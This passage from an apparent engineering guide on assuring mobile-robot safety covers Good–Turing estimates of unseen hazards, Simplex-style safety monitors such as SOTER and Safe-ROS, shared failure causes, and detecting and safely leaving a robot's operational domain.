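Combinatorial coverage can help choose data as well as physical tests. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used it to select difficult test sets of handwritten digits. An integrator could use the same count to find that its site photographs include rain and crouching workers, but never in the same photograph.

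### Estimating what nobody has seen

All the methods so far look for particular omissions. A statistical method called Good–Turing estimation instead estimates how often the robot will encounter something new. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. If f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in a log of n encounters, the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is approximately

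f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one encounter from the log. Its type will be missing from the remaining encounters only if it occurred once, so the share of encounters that would have been new to the rest of the log is f₁ / n.

Suppose the example robot's log contains 2,000 encounters, and 14 are of types that occurred only once, such as a dog, a rolling barrel and a worker carrying a ladder. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 14 / 2,000, or 0.7%. At 50 encounters a day, the robot will meet a new type about once every three days.

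The standard error of this estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. With six such types, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points, and the 95% range is about 0.2% to 1.2%. The robot could therefore meet a new type anywhere from every other day to once every ten days.

Several things can make the estimate wrong:

*Coarse categories* make the estimate too low. If the integrator merges the ladder carrier and eleven other rare types into "person", the number of one-off types falls from 14 to 2 and the estimate falls to 0.1%, although the yard is no safer. Very fine categories make the estimate too high, because almost every encounter is new if the integrator records the colour of every jacket. The integrator should define the types before counting, and separate two cases whenever the robot might detect them differently or need to respond differently.

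Pal and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They sorted data from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 categories by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each time, a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples. When they divided the data even more finely, about 95% of it was in categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in hospital records and present this as evidence that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence because both percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided the data. The researchers also calculated both percentages from sample frequencies, which give no weight to categories that never occurred.

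The mix of encounters changes with the seasons, so future encounters may not resemble past ones. At 50 encounters a day, a log of 2,000 takes 40 days to collect, so an estimate from a log begun in June does not apply in January. The integrator should log encounters for a full year and calculate a separate estimate for each season.

*A new site* breaks the same assumption. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton of Bosch recalls that Volvo had trained its automated driving system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk. When the company tested the system in Australia in 2017, kangaroos' movements confused it. Volvo could not have predicted this by counting rare encounters on Swedish roads.

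*Repeated encounters*, such as video frames of the same person, count for less than the same number of independent encounters, because Good–Turing estimation assumes independence. If one contractor brings four unusual machines on the same day, the four new types come from a single unusual event.

### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that rare events can have a *heavy tail*, meaning there may be so many kinds that together they remain common, although each is extremely unlikely. In that case, finding and fixing them one at a time makes little progress.

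Suppose that 1% of the example robot's encounters belong to rare types that it handles badly at first. In one case there are ten such types, each making up one encounter in 1,000. In the other there are 10,000 types, each making up one encounter in a million. The integrator fixes every type as soon as it appears. The table gives the share of future encounters that still belong to unfixed types.

| Encounters so far | Ten rare types | 10,000 very rare types |
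|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,000 (one robot, 40 days) | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| 18,250 (one robot, one year) | almost 0 | 0.98% |
| 547,500 (thirty robots, one year) | almost 0 | 0.58% |

A year of operation solves the problem if there are ten types, but if there are 10,000, thirty robots working for a year reduce it by less than half. The integrator cannot tell which case applies from the number of fixes, but the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the number of types seen only once, helps. After 2,000 encounters, the log would contain about three such types in the first case and about 20 in the second. If their number grows almost as fast as the log, the tail is heavy.

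The best reply is that the robot does not have to recognise everything it meets. The laser scanner stops it in the same way for a dog, a barrel or a person carrying a ladder, so thousands of rare types can share one safe response. At 0.35 new types a day, the robot meets one about every 69 hours. To keep dangerous failures from new types below 10⁻⁶ per hour, no more than about one in 14,600 of these encounters can end in a dangerous failure. A scanner that stops the robot for any sufficiently large and reflective object at beam height may come close to this, but a catalogue of known objects could not achieve it.

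The tail is then a problem mainly when the scanner cannot detect something or when stopping is the wrong response. The scanner's beam passes through a pane of glass, under raised forks and over an open drain. The integrator should concentrate reviews and trials on these cases. Stopping is not always safe for a drone or a legged robot that can fall, so Koopman's argument is stronger for these robots.

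Another reply is that engineers can create rare combinations in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur, which is NIST's main argument for combinatorial testing. This works for new combinations of known conditions, such as a crouching worker in rain at dusk, but it cannot produce a condition that nobody has thought of.

Burton advises restricting the domain until there is a convincing argument for safety in all the remaining scenarios. This suits an inspection robot better than a car, because a site owner can lock a gate to keep people out, which isn't possible on a public road. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting rare types by the harm they could cause, but nobody knows how much harm a type that has never occurred could cause.

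### What a defensible claim looks like

For the example robot, the completeness claim might read as follows. All its figures are illustrative.

> With the gate locked and forklifts excluded, every hazardous scenario we know of in this hall and yard has a safety measure. Our list is based on separate reviews by an engineer, a shift supervisor and a cleaner, a hazard analysis of every decision the robot makes, and a year of encounters recorded by fixed cameras. Physical tests cover every pair of listed values, and simulated tests cover every group of three. We estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of encounters, or about one a week, will be of a type missing from our log. The scanner stops the robot in any of these encounters it can detect. For objects it cannot detect, we rely on the opaque strip along the glass and a weekly inspection of the route.

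The 0.3% assumes 50 encounters a day for a year (18,250 in total), with 40 types of encounter that occurred once and 15 that occurred twice. The central estimate is 0.22%, and uncertainty in the count puts the upper limit at about 0.3%. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, ask for the camera recordings and walk the route to look for anything missing from the list.

The integrator should write known doubts beside the claim, as with the defeaters for a service record. For example, all three reviewers may work for the same company, or the cameras may have been off for two weeks in February. If the winter was mild, the log will not show how people and machines move around the yard in deep snow. The integrator should exclude deep snow from the domain until it has recorded encounters in those conditions.

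## Placing a safety monitor around unproven parts

The example robot's navigation software controls the robot's speed and direction, but it has no certificate, no usable service record and too much code for a small integrator to assess. The integrator can still use it if a simpler monitor can take control from it before the robot does harm.

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. An unproven controller, such as the navigation software, normally runs the robot. Several times a second, a monitor checks whether the robot is about to break a safety rule. If it is, the monitor gives control to a simple, verified fallback controller. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled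 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback does not have to do the robot's job. If a standstill is safe, a fallback that only brakes is enough.

### When to switch

The fallback must still be able to keep the robot safe when the monitor switches to it. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s toward a wall 10 cm away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to act well before the robot breaks the rule.

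Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, give an exact condition for a monitor that runs every Δ seconds. Let S be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely, and let Reach(s, 2Δ) be every state the robot could get to from its current state s within 2Δ, whatever the unproven controller commands. The monitor switches as soon as

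Reach(s, 2Δ) ⊄ S

The monitor switches to the fallback if any of those states is outside S. One Δ covers the wait until its next check, and the other gives the fallback time to run at least once.

When a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed, the monitor has to switch when the gap falls to the robot's stopping distance, calculated with a reaction time of 2Δ. For the example robot on the wet floor, this distance is 1.2 m, as before, if the monitor runs every 0.1 s. If it runs every 0.5 s, the distance grows to 2.0 m, so the robot has to brake much earlier.

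The integrator needs to know only the range of commands the unproven controller can give. This is a great advantage with bought-in software, but the safety calculation has to allow for the worst command, such as sudden acceleration.

Control returns to the navigation software only when the robot is so far inside S that no command could take it out of S within 2Δ. Otherwise control could switch back and forth at the boundary.

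### The SOTER drones

Desai and colleagues tried this on a 3DR Iris drone with the off-the-shelf PX4 autopilot. PX4's low-level controller is optimised for speed, and it overshot in fast turns and strayed into areas with obstacles. The drone averaged 10 seconds on a test route with this controller alone, 24 seconds with only the verified fallback, and 14 seconds when a monitor switched between them.

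They also ran 104 hours of simulation, in which the drone flew about 1,500 km. The unproven controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks prevented a potential failure 109 times. However, the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each crash, the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough. If these crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, the fallback was too late in 24% of emergencies.

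Desai and colleagues had proved that the drone would stay safe, but the proof assumes that the fallback runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. They believe a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes, but they did not test one. They also assumed fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind, and accurate estimates of the drone's position. None of these assumptions would hold for a robot among people in a yard without further work.

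In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues adapted the framework to ROS and tested it in simulation with two delivery robots. The robots had separate checks for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low battery. These checks can trigger different fallbacks at the same time, such as waiting for the other robot to pass and driving to the charger. The programmers had to set the priorities by hand, and put collisions first and the battery last. An integrator who uses the same order should check that a robot with a nearly empty battery can wait without running out of charge.

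### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for an AgileX Scout Mini, the chassis used in the Manchester workshop's nuclear case. Standard ROS software located the robot on a stored map, planned its route and sent speed commands to the motors. The monitor enforced a single requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

The monitor's decision program is written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that store statements, called beliefs, and act on them. A Java program reads the LiDAR scan and adds the belief "too close" if the smallest distance is below 5 cm. The decision program's only rule then sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped". A third program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally passes on every speed command, but after a stop command it replaces each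 one with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues checked the decision program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. They confirmed that whenever the program registers that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped.

The interceptor was modelled in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. A proof shows that the model sends only zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise passes on commands unchanged.

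They then sent the robot to three inspection points and back, first in a simulated nuclear store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the monitor stopped the robot often, even after they adjusted the navigation settings to keep its routes away from unsafe areas. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles before and during the runs, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. They do not report how many runs they made or how much space was left when the robot stopped.

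### What the proofs cover

The requirement uses the word "immediately", but the proved property uses "eventually", because the model checker cannot handle explicit times. A program that sent the stop command an hour late would satisfy the property. The property is also about a belief, not the robot's motion. The program adds this belief as soon as it has sent the command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped, so the property would still hold if someone cut the cable to the motors.

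Even a short delay matters when the limit is 5 cm. Nesti and colleagues used the same chassis, and their LiDAR produced a scan every 0.1 s. The table shows how far a robot travels if it reacts after 0.1 s and then brakes at 1.0 m/s², the illustrative dry-floor figure for the example robot.

| Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
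| 0.5 m/s | 5 cm | 12.5 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 10 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm |
| 3.0 m/s | 30 cm | 450 cm | 480 cm |

At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels the full 5 cm during the delay. With these figures, it could stop in time only at about 0.23 m/s or slower, while the Scout Mini can reach about 3 m/s. A rule with a fixed distance needs a speed limit, or the distance has to grow with speed.

A reviewer should also check what point the 5 cm threshold is measured from. The published code compares it with the smallest distance in the LiDAR scan, which is measured from the sensor rather than the robot's bumper. Unless another step corrects for this, an obstacle 5 cm from the sensor could already be touching the chassis.

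The Dafny proof applies to a model of the interceptor, while the robot runs a separate Python program. The two seem to differ on when a stop ends. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but Benjumea and colleagues describe the real interceptor as resuming when no new stop requests arrive. The model also sends the zero-speed command only when the next navigation command comes in. If the navigation software froze while the robot was moving, a stop request would produce no output, and the robot would stop only if the chassis had its own time limit on old commands.

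A more serious weakness of both versions is that the interceptor keeps passing on every navigation command if the monitor crashes before requesting a stop. The robot then drives on without protection, and nothing in the design alerts anyone. Certified safety equipment instead treats a lost signal as a command to stop.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their work. They call it a proof of concept and say its guarantees apply mainly to the monitor's internal decisions, since the proofs leave out perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors. They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, and that nobody has verified the operating system to functional safety standards. Like the humanoid's stop, this one therefore has no PFHD or performance level.

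The decision program has only one rule, so an engineer could check it by reading it. Model checking would be more useful for a monitor with dozens of rules that might conflict.

### Shared causes of failure

In Safe-ROS, the monitor and the navigation software used the same LiDAR and computer. If the laser passes through a glass wall, the navigation software may plan a route through the glass, and the monitor will not detect the wall either. Benjumea and colleagues write that a final version should have independent and diverse systems, ideally with separate processors and sensors.

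A small overlap between the navigation software's misses and the monitor's can remove most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the navigation software's misses are caused by glass that the monitor cannot detect either, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 encounters, which is 100 times as often.

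Shared software can also cause a monitor and the system it watches to fail together. The Safe-ROS monitor and navigation software both relied on a program that converts the LiDAR's 3D points into a flat scan. If that program drops an overhanging shelf, neither detects it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor loses its guarantee if it uses data from a learned function that also feeds the function it watches. The paper allows a monitor to use a learned function's output if there is no such connection. In its example, a car's obstacle monitor uses the lane markings found by the main software to ignore obstacles in other lanes, which avoids unnecessary braking.

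Their proof covers the flow of data between functions, and they separately assume that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still. In their test, the lane markings and obstacle detections came from one neural network with the same camera and LiDAR inputs, so a reviewer could reasonably doubt that the two would fail independently.

Running the safety monitor on a separate computer is not enough to make it independent of the unproven parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory as resources the two may still share, and which the safety case must analyse. *Physical AI* (2026) describes how such resources can fail. For example, an overheated processor can slow down and delay the robot's reactions, and low battery voltage can cause an unexpected shutdown.

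Two published designs separate the computing in different ways. Nesti and colleagues kept the monitor and a neural controller on one board, but used a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. This saves space and power, but the two still share the board, and the monitor's side needed Linux, ROS 2 and two processor cores, which is a lot for a part that should be simple. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026) put the safety functions of *AVD*, a remotely driven wheelchair platform, on a separate microcontroller with no operating system. They acknowledge that the prototype's microcontroller still shares its power supply and wiring with the main computer.

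A second copy of the same monitor does not protect against design errors, because both copies contain them. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) applies this idea to a farm robot, proposing separate LiDAR and camera channels with different algorithms and processors.

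The example robot already has a separate monitor, because its laser scanner, safety controller and certified drives can stop it without the navigation software. This illustrative table lists several things the monitor may still share with that software.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Laser light | it passes through the glass partition | the opaque strip, or an ultrasonic sensor in the hall |
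| Battery | a voltage drop shuts down both computers | brakes that close without power and can stop a moving robot |
| Enclosure | the fan fails in July and both computers overheat | a temperature switch that stops the robot |
| Sensor bracket | a knock tilts the scanner and the LiDAR upwards | separate brackets and a daily check |

### Timing, priority and false stops

A reviewer should ask for the longest delay, rather than the average, between the obstacle appearing and the brake acting, measured while the computer is busy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the monitor took 0.028 ms on average to make a decision but 4.13 ms in the worst case, almost 150 times as long. Both were well within the 50 ms available, though Jäger and colleagues say the worst case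 needs more analysis.

The delay between a computer crash and braking matters too. Chandra and colleagues' main computer is meant to send a signal every 0.1 s to show that it is working. If five in a row are missing, the microcontroller sets the motors to neutral 0.5 s after the last valid message and applies the brake 1 s later. Stopping when the signal is lost is the right principle, but these delays would be too long for the example robot. At 1.0 m/s, it could roll up to 1.5 m before the brake acted. Chandra and colleagues list the response as specified, not tested.

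They also set a strict order of priority, with the emergency stop first, followed by the obstacle monitor, the wheelchair user's joystick and the remote driver. The monitor can stop the chair but cannot start or steer it, so a false alarm cannot set the chair moving. But the emergency stop still depends on the microcontroller, and they admit that a motor-enable signal stuck on remains a gap in the design. For any robot, a reviewer should have someone trigger a stop and then send full-speed commands from every possible source, including the remote control and any maintenance software. If any of these commands moves the robot, the monitor does not have priority.

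A safety monitor that checks ten times a second makes 54,000 checks in a 90-minute patrol. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about five times per patrol. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about one false stop every 1,850 patrols if the alarms are independent, and would add only 10 cm to the stopping distance at 1.0 m/s. But heavy rain can disturb many scans in a row, so the integrator has to count false stops in real weather.

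To reduce false stops, Nesti and colleagues shrank the protected area at the sides of their robot because the corridor was only about two metres wide. They argued that the smaller distances were sufficient because the neural controller could not command more than 1 m/s. This reasoning makes the monitor depend on the controller it is supposed to check. In their simulated cyberattack, the limit rose to 2 m/s, so the argument for the side distances no longer applied, although the robot still completed the course.

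### A simple cut-off or a monitor that can steer

Benjumea and colleagues say that a hardware cut-off could do what their monitor does now. A cut-off has fewer parts, needs no map, and is much easier to give a performance level. They chose software because they want later versions to do more, such as returning the robot to a door.

That could be useful because, in their present design, the interceptor blocks every speed command after a stop, including one to reverse. A robot that has stopped 4 cm from a wall will therefore stay there until somebody moves it or overrides the monitor. This is a nuisance in a storage hall, but in a radioactive room a person may have to go in, which the robot was meant to prevent.

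A fallback that steers is much harder to assure, because it relies on knowing where the robot is and how it will move. Jäger and colleagues built one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. The monitor predicted the robot's position a short time ahead and switched to the fallback if the fallback could not recover from that position. In a simulation with idealised motion, looking one step (0.05 s) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. They then drove the real robot in circles at 1.0 m/s and injected faults.

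| Look-ahead | Furthest from the path on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues found by trial that only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within 1 m in every configuration, so the original proof does not establish that this look-ahead is sufficient. For their final test, with a learned controller on an urban track, they chose a look-ahead of 0.60 s, which they had not tried in the circles. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, but the test had only three runs.

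They also considered two alternatives to a complete switch. A safety filter changes the unproven controller's command as little as possible, but it can turn on and off rapidly near the limit, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands gradually, which is smoother but difficult to prove safe. For example, if the navigation software steers left round a pillar and the fallback steers right, the average of the two commands sends the robot straight into the pillar.

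The example robot should have the simple cut-off. Its scanner and certified drives already provide one, and it can stand still almost anywhere on its route. The integrator can change the route to avoid the few places where it must not stop, such as a fire exit, which costs much less than assuring a fallback that steers. A drone can't use the simple cut-off because it would fall without power.

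## Detecting the boundary and leaving it safely

The example robot's scanner and brakes protect people only while the yard stays within the operational domain. If fog cuts visibility to 30 m during a patrol, SICK no longer guarantees that the scanner will detect a person, and the evidence that the robot will stop for them no longer applies. The safety case needs a separate argument for the edge of the domain and for conditions outside it.

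In Stage 7 of the York guidance, SACE, Hawkins and colleagues divide this argument into three claims: the robot detects when it is leaving its domain, it follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside, and it stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works through such an argument for automated vehicles, describes preventing exits from the domain as a core aim but treats them as inevitable in an open environment.

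The integrator starts by describing the conditions just outside the domain and asking what the robot would do there if it kept operating normally. The example robot would drive at full speed in fog with an unreliable scanner, and it would slide on a snowy ramp.

Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which a robot can end up operating autonomously outside its domain. Conditions may change without warning, as when a flash flood covers a road. The robot may fail to recognise the boundary or recognise it too late. The boundary may also be vague. For example, their agricultural robot is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and nobody has defined when sleet counts as snow. The robot may have nobody to hand over to, or may take too long to leave autonomous mode. Better sensors would not help with a vague boundary or a missing operator.

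### Limits a sensor can measure

A sensor can measure some limits directly, but its reading applies only where the sensor is. The rows below are illustrative, and the radiation row is for a robot in a nuclear store.

| Limit | What the robot measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature beside the computer | air temperature in the enclosure | a hot spot on the processor |
| Slope of the ramp | tilt of the chassis | the slope ahead, until the wheels are on it |
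| Light on the route | illuminance at the mast | a dark corner 10 m further on |
| Radiation | dose rate at the detector | a stronger source behind shielding |

A tilt sensor detects that the robot has crossed a slope limit, but not that it is about to. A surveyed map gives earlier warning of fixed features such as ramps.

When a robot can't measure a quantity directly, it can use a *proxy*, a related quantity that it can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose domain has a maximum rainfall. The car has no rain gauge, but its automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting at a rainfall below the limit, so the car treats rapid wiping as the boundary. This proxy is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit. The integrator has to check that they still do when the sensor is old or dirty.

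A robot may also use a simpler boundary than the real one. In another of their examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but in flight it applies a wind speed limit of 12 km/h. This is safe only if it also applies the limit to gusts. If it compares 12 km/h with a ten-minute average, it will accept an average of 10 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h.

### Limits that must be inferred

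No sensor measures whether a person detector is working well or whether an object is of an unfamiliar kind. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor and build one of each for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first monitor checks operating conditions against fixed rules. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with six permitted ranges, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these. The second monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* data. It calculates four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any property is extreme compared with the training images. The third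 monitor stores the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and raises an alarm when new values fall outside that range.

The domain requires clear daylight, but the first monitor cannot check this condition because the image set contains no weather data. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the test images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so only the other two monitors could have detected the change.

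They also found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the published training set, or 64%, lay inside their stated domain. They could remove the rest before training, but the buyer of a pretrained detector usually cannot. Without the training images, the buyer cannot build the second monitor properly either. Photographs from the yard would be a poor substitute, because a monitor based on them detects what is unusual there, which may differ from what the detector never learned. The third monitor suits a buyer better if the supplier gives access to the network's internal values.

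An alarm for unfamiliar input can go off while the robot is still inside its domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate this with road signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign if it appears in only a few training images. The cause can also be in the robot, such as a camera mounting that has worn loose and vibrates. The robot can respond to all of these with the same caution, but the integrator has to find the cause afterwards, because a loose camera needs a mechanic and an unlearned sign needs more training data.

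A monitor that is a neural network raises the same questions as the model it monitors. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such monitors for this reason, noting that each would need its own operational domain. An integrator can still use one if its alarms can only slow or stop the robot, and if the safety case does not count the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

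Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link a model's uncertainty to the measured conditions of the domain. Using a self-parking car as their example, they start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions that a sensor can measure, including rain, fog, light and speed. They then build a Bayesian network, a diagram that stores the probability of each event given its causes. One input is the detector's uncertainty, which they estimate by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the answers. While the car drives, the network uses the current conditions to calculate how likely the detector is to work.

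A small invented version for the example robot's person detector shows the principle. Suppose site tests give these miss rates:

| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 4% |
| Rain | 3% | 12% |

The light sensor reports dim conditions, and the rain sensor gives an 80% probability of rain. The miss rate in dim light is 12% with rain and 4% without, so the expected miss rate is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%. If the domain allows at most 5%, the robot is outside it, although dim light or rain alone would have been acceptable.

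The answer's accuracy depends on the probabilities in the table. In the parking example, experts supply the first values, and simulation or operating data can refine them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to learn the limits of the domain from simulated runs, but the rules they publish contradict one another. One rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another, in otherwise identical conditions, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it unless the rain is very heavy. Their software is a proof of concept, and an engineer should review any learned boundary before a robot relies on it.

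### When to turn back

A robot that reacts only when it reaches a limit will spend the whole trip to shelter outside its domain. It has to turn back earlier, at

threshold = limit + rate of change × time to shelter

Suppose visibility must stay above 50 m, fog is reducing it by 10 m a minute, and the hall is three minutes away. The robot must turn back when visibility falls to 50 + 10 × 3 = 80 m. A marker post 50 m away is too close for this decision, so the site needs another at 80 m.

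The result depends on assumptions that may fail in the same weather. At 1.0 m/s, for example, the robot covers 180 m in three minutes. If wet ground forces it to slow to 0.70 m/s, the same trip takes 4.3 minutes.

| Assumption | Turn back at |
|---|---|
| As above | 80 m |
| Wet ground, so the trip takes 4.3 minutes | 93 m |
| A new visibility reading only every two minutes | 100 m |
| Fog thickens by 20 m a minute | 110 m |
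| All three changes together | 176 m |

The integrator should take the rate from the fastest change in local weather records, because an average would leave the robot outside its domain in about half of all fogs. If the resulting threshold leads to too many cancelled patrols, it is better to shorten the route than to reduce the margin. Under the original assumptions, a robot that is never more than a minute from shelter can stay out until visibility falls to 60 m. The robot can also reduce its activity in steps. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), on driverless cars, describes monitors that trigger restricted operation as a limit approaches. The example robot might drop the far end of the yard from its route when visibility falls to 120 m and go home at 80 m.

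When conditions hover around a single threshold, the robot can switch back and forth, just as it can between a controller and its fallback. If visibility readings alternate between 79 and 81 m, it may keep turning round in the middle of the yard. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a 90% humidity limit on a day when humidity is close to 90%. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the robot as outside the boundary for a minimum period and biasing detection towards early recognition. The example robot could turn back at 80 m and resume only after visibility has stayed above 100 m for 15 minutes.

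### Missed exits and false alarms

Suppose a robot runs for 1,000 hours and conditions leave the domain 10 times. Its monitor misses 5% of these exits and raises 100 false alarms. On average, the monitor detects 9.5 exits and misses 0.5. Only 9.5 of its 109.5 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

The low share does not mean that the monitor is badly made. Exits are rare, so even a modest number of false alarms outnumbers them. Changing the monitor's sensitivity reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as in these illustrative settings:

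| Exits missed | False alarms | Exits unnoticed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 5% | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 44% |

With the middle setting, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 exits goes unnoticed. The average is 0.5 unnoticed exits in 1,000 hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 500 times the upper end of the PL d band. The integrator therefore also has to show that at most one in 500 unnoticed exits would leave somebody unprotected, for instance because the scanner usually still works a little beyond its stated limits.

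The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the robot responds to them. If it waits half an hour for a member of staff after each alarm, 100 false alarms take up 50 hours, or 5% of the operating time. Staff who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may also stop checking carefully. If the robot only slows down for a minute, 400 false alarms take up less than seven hours, and the integrator can use the most sensitive setting.

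*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence for simulated robot arms by saving the state of each task at many points and restarting it from there with different responses. Of 66 failed tasks in one set, 14 had a point from which continuing gave roughly even odds of success. When the robot could also perform a scripted recovery, such as letting go and pulling back, the number rose to 34. If the only response was to stop and start again, even an otherwise perfect failure detector could raise false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful tasks before the wasted restarts took more time than the detector saved. But this limit is based on time, and a failed task in the simulation merely ran out of it. Many more false alarms are worth accepting where a missed exit can injure someone.

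Results from physical robots are encouraging, but the samples are small. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials of a robot packing reels, in which the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake. By the formula used earlier for the ten walkers, no mistaken recoveries in 40 trials is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

### Crossing the boundary

Hawkins and colleagues define four states for the robot, based on whether it is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Operating autonomously outside the domain carries the most risk, and the robot should stay in that state as briefly as possible. It should never *start* autonomous operation outside its domain. If a supervisor presses "resume" while the yard is still foggy, the example robot should not restart autonomous operation.

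The integrator examines four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the robot may recognise the boundary too early or too late, be wrong about it altogether, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. Re-entry is easy to neglect because returning to the domain normally reduces risk, but a robot that wrongly concludes that the fog has lifted will speed up while still in it.

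A common plan is to hand control to a person when the robot reaches the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car. At 1.0 m/s, the example robot would travel 35 m in that time. An operator who seldom has to intervene also loses practice, and is usually called on in difficult conditions. The operator may even misunderstand a safe manoeuvre and override it. The robot should therefore reach a safe state by itself before calling for help.

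Frequent handovers add to the problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates by itself only where the channel is wide enough, so on a route of varying width it repeatedly passes control to the crew and takes it back. The ship may keep control where the channel is too narrow, or hand it over when nobody on the bridge is ready. A route with wider channels avoids many of these handovers.

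### When standing still is unsafe

The minimum-risk state depends on the robot and on why it left its domain. Sometimes the robot can go back. For example, a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise. A car in a storm cannot change the weather, so it needs a different minimum-risk state.

A drone cannot safely cut its power in flight, and hovering drains its battery. Landing is usually the best choice, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a drone blown out to sea may have only water beneath it. It then needs enough battery in reserve to fly back against the wind, and it must be able to locate land without contact with its base.

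Cutting power to a legged robot makes it fall, as with the humanoid described earlier. Even returning to a neutral stance can be dangerous on a slippery floor or among people, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*.

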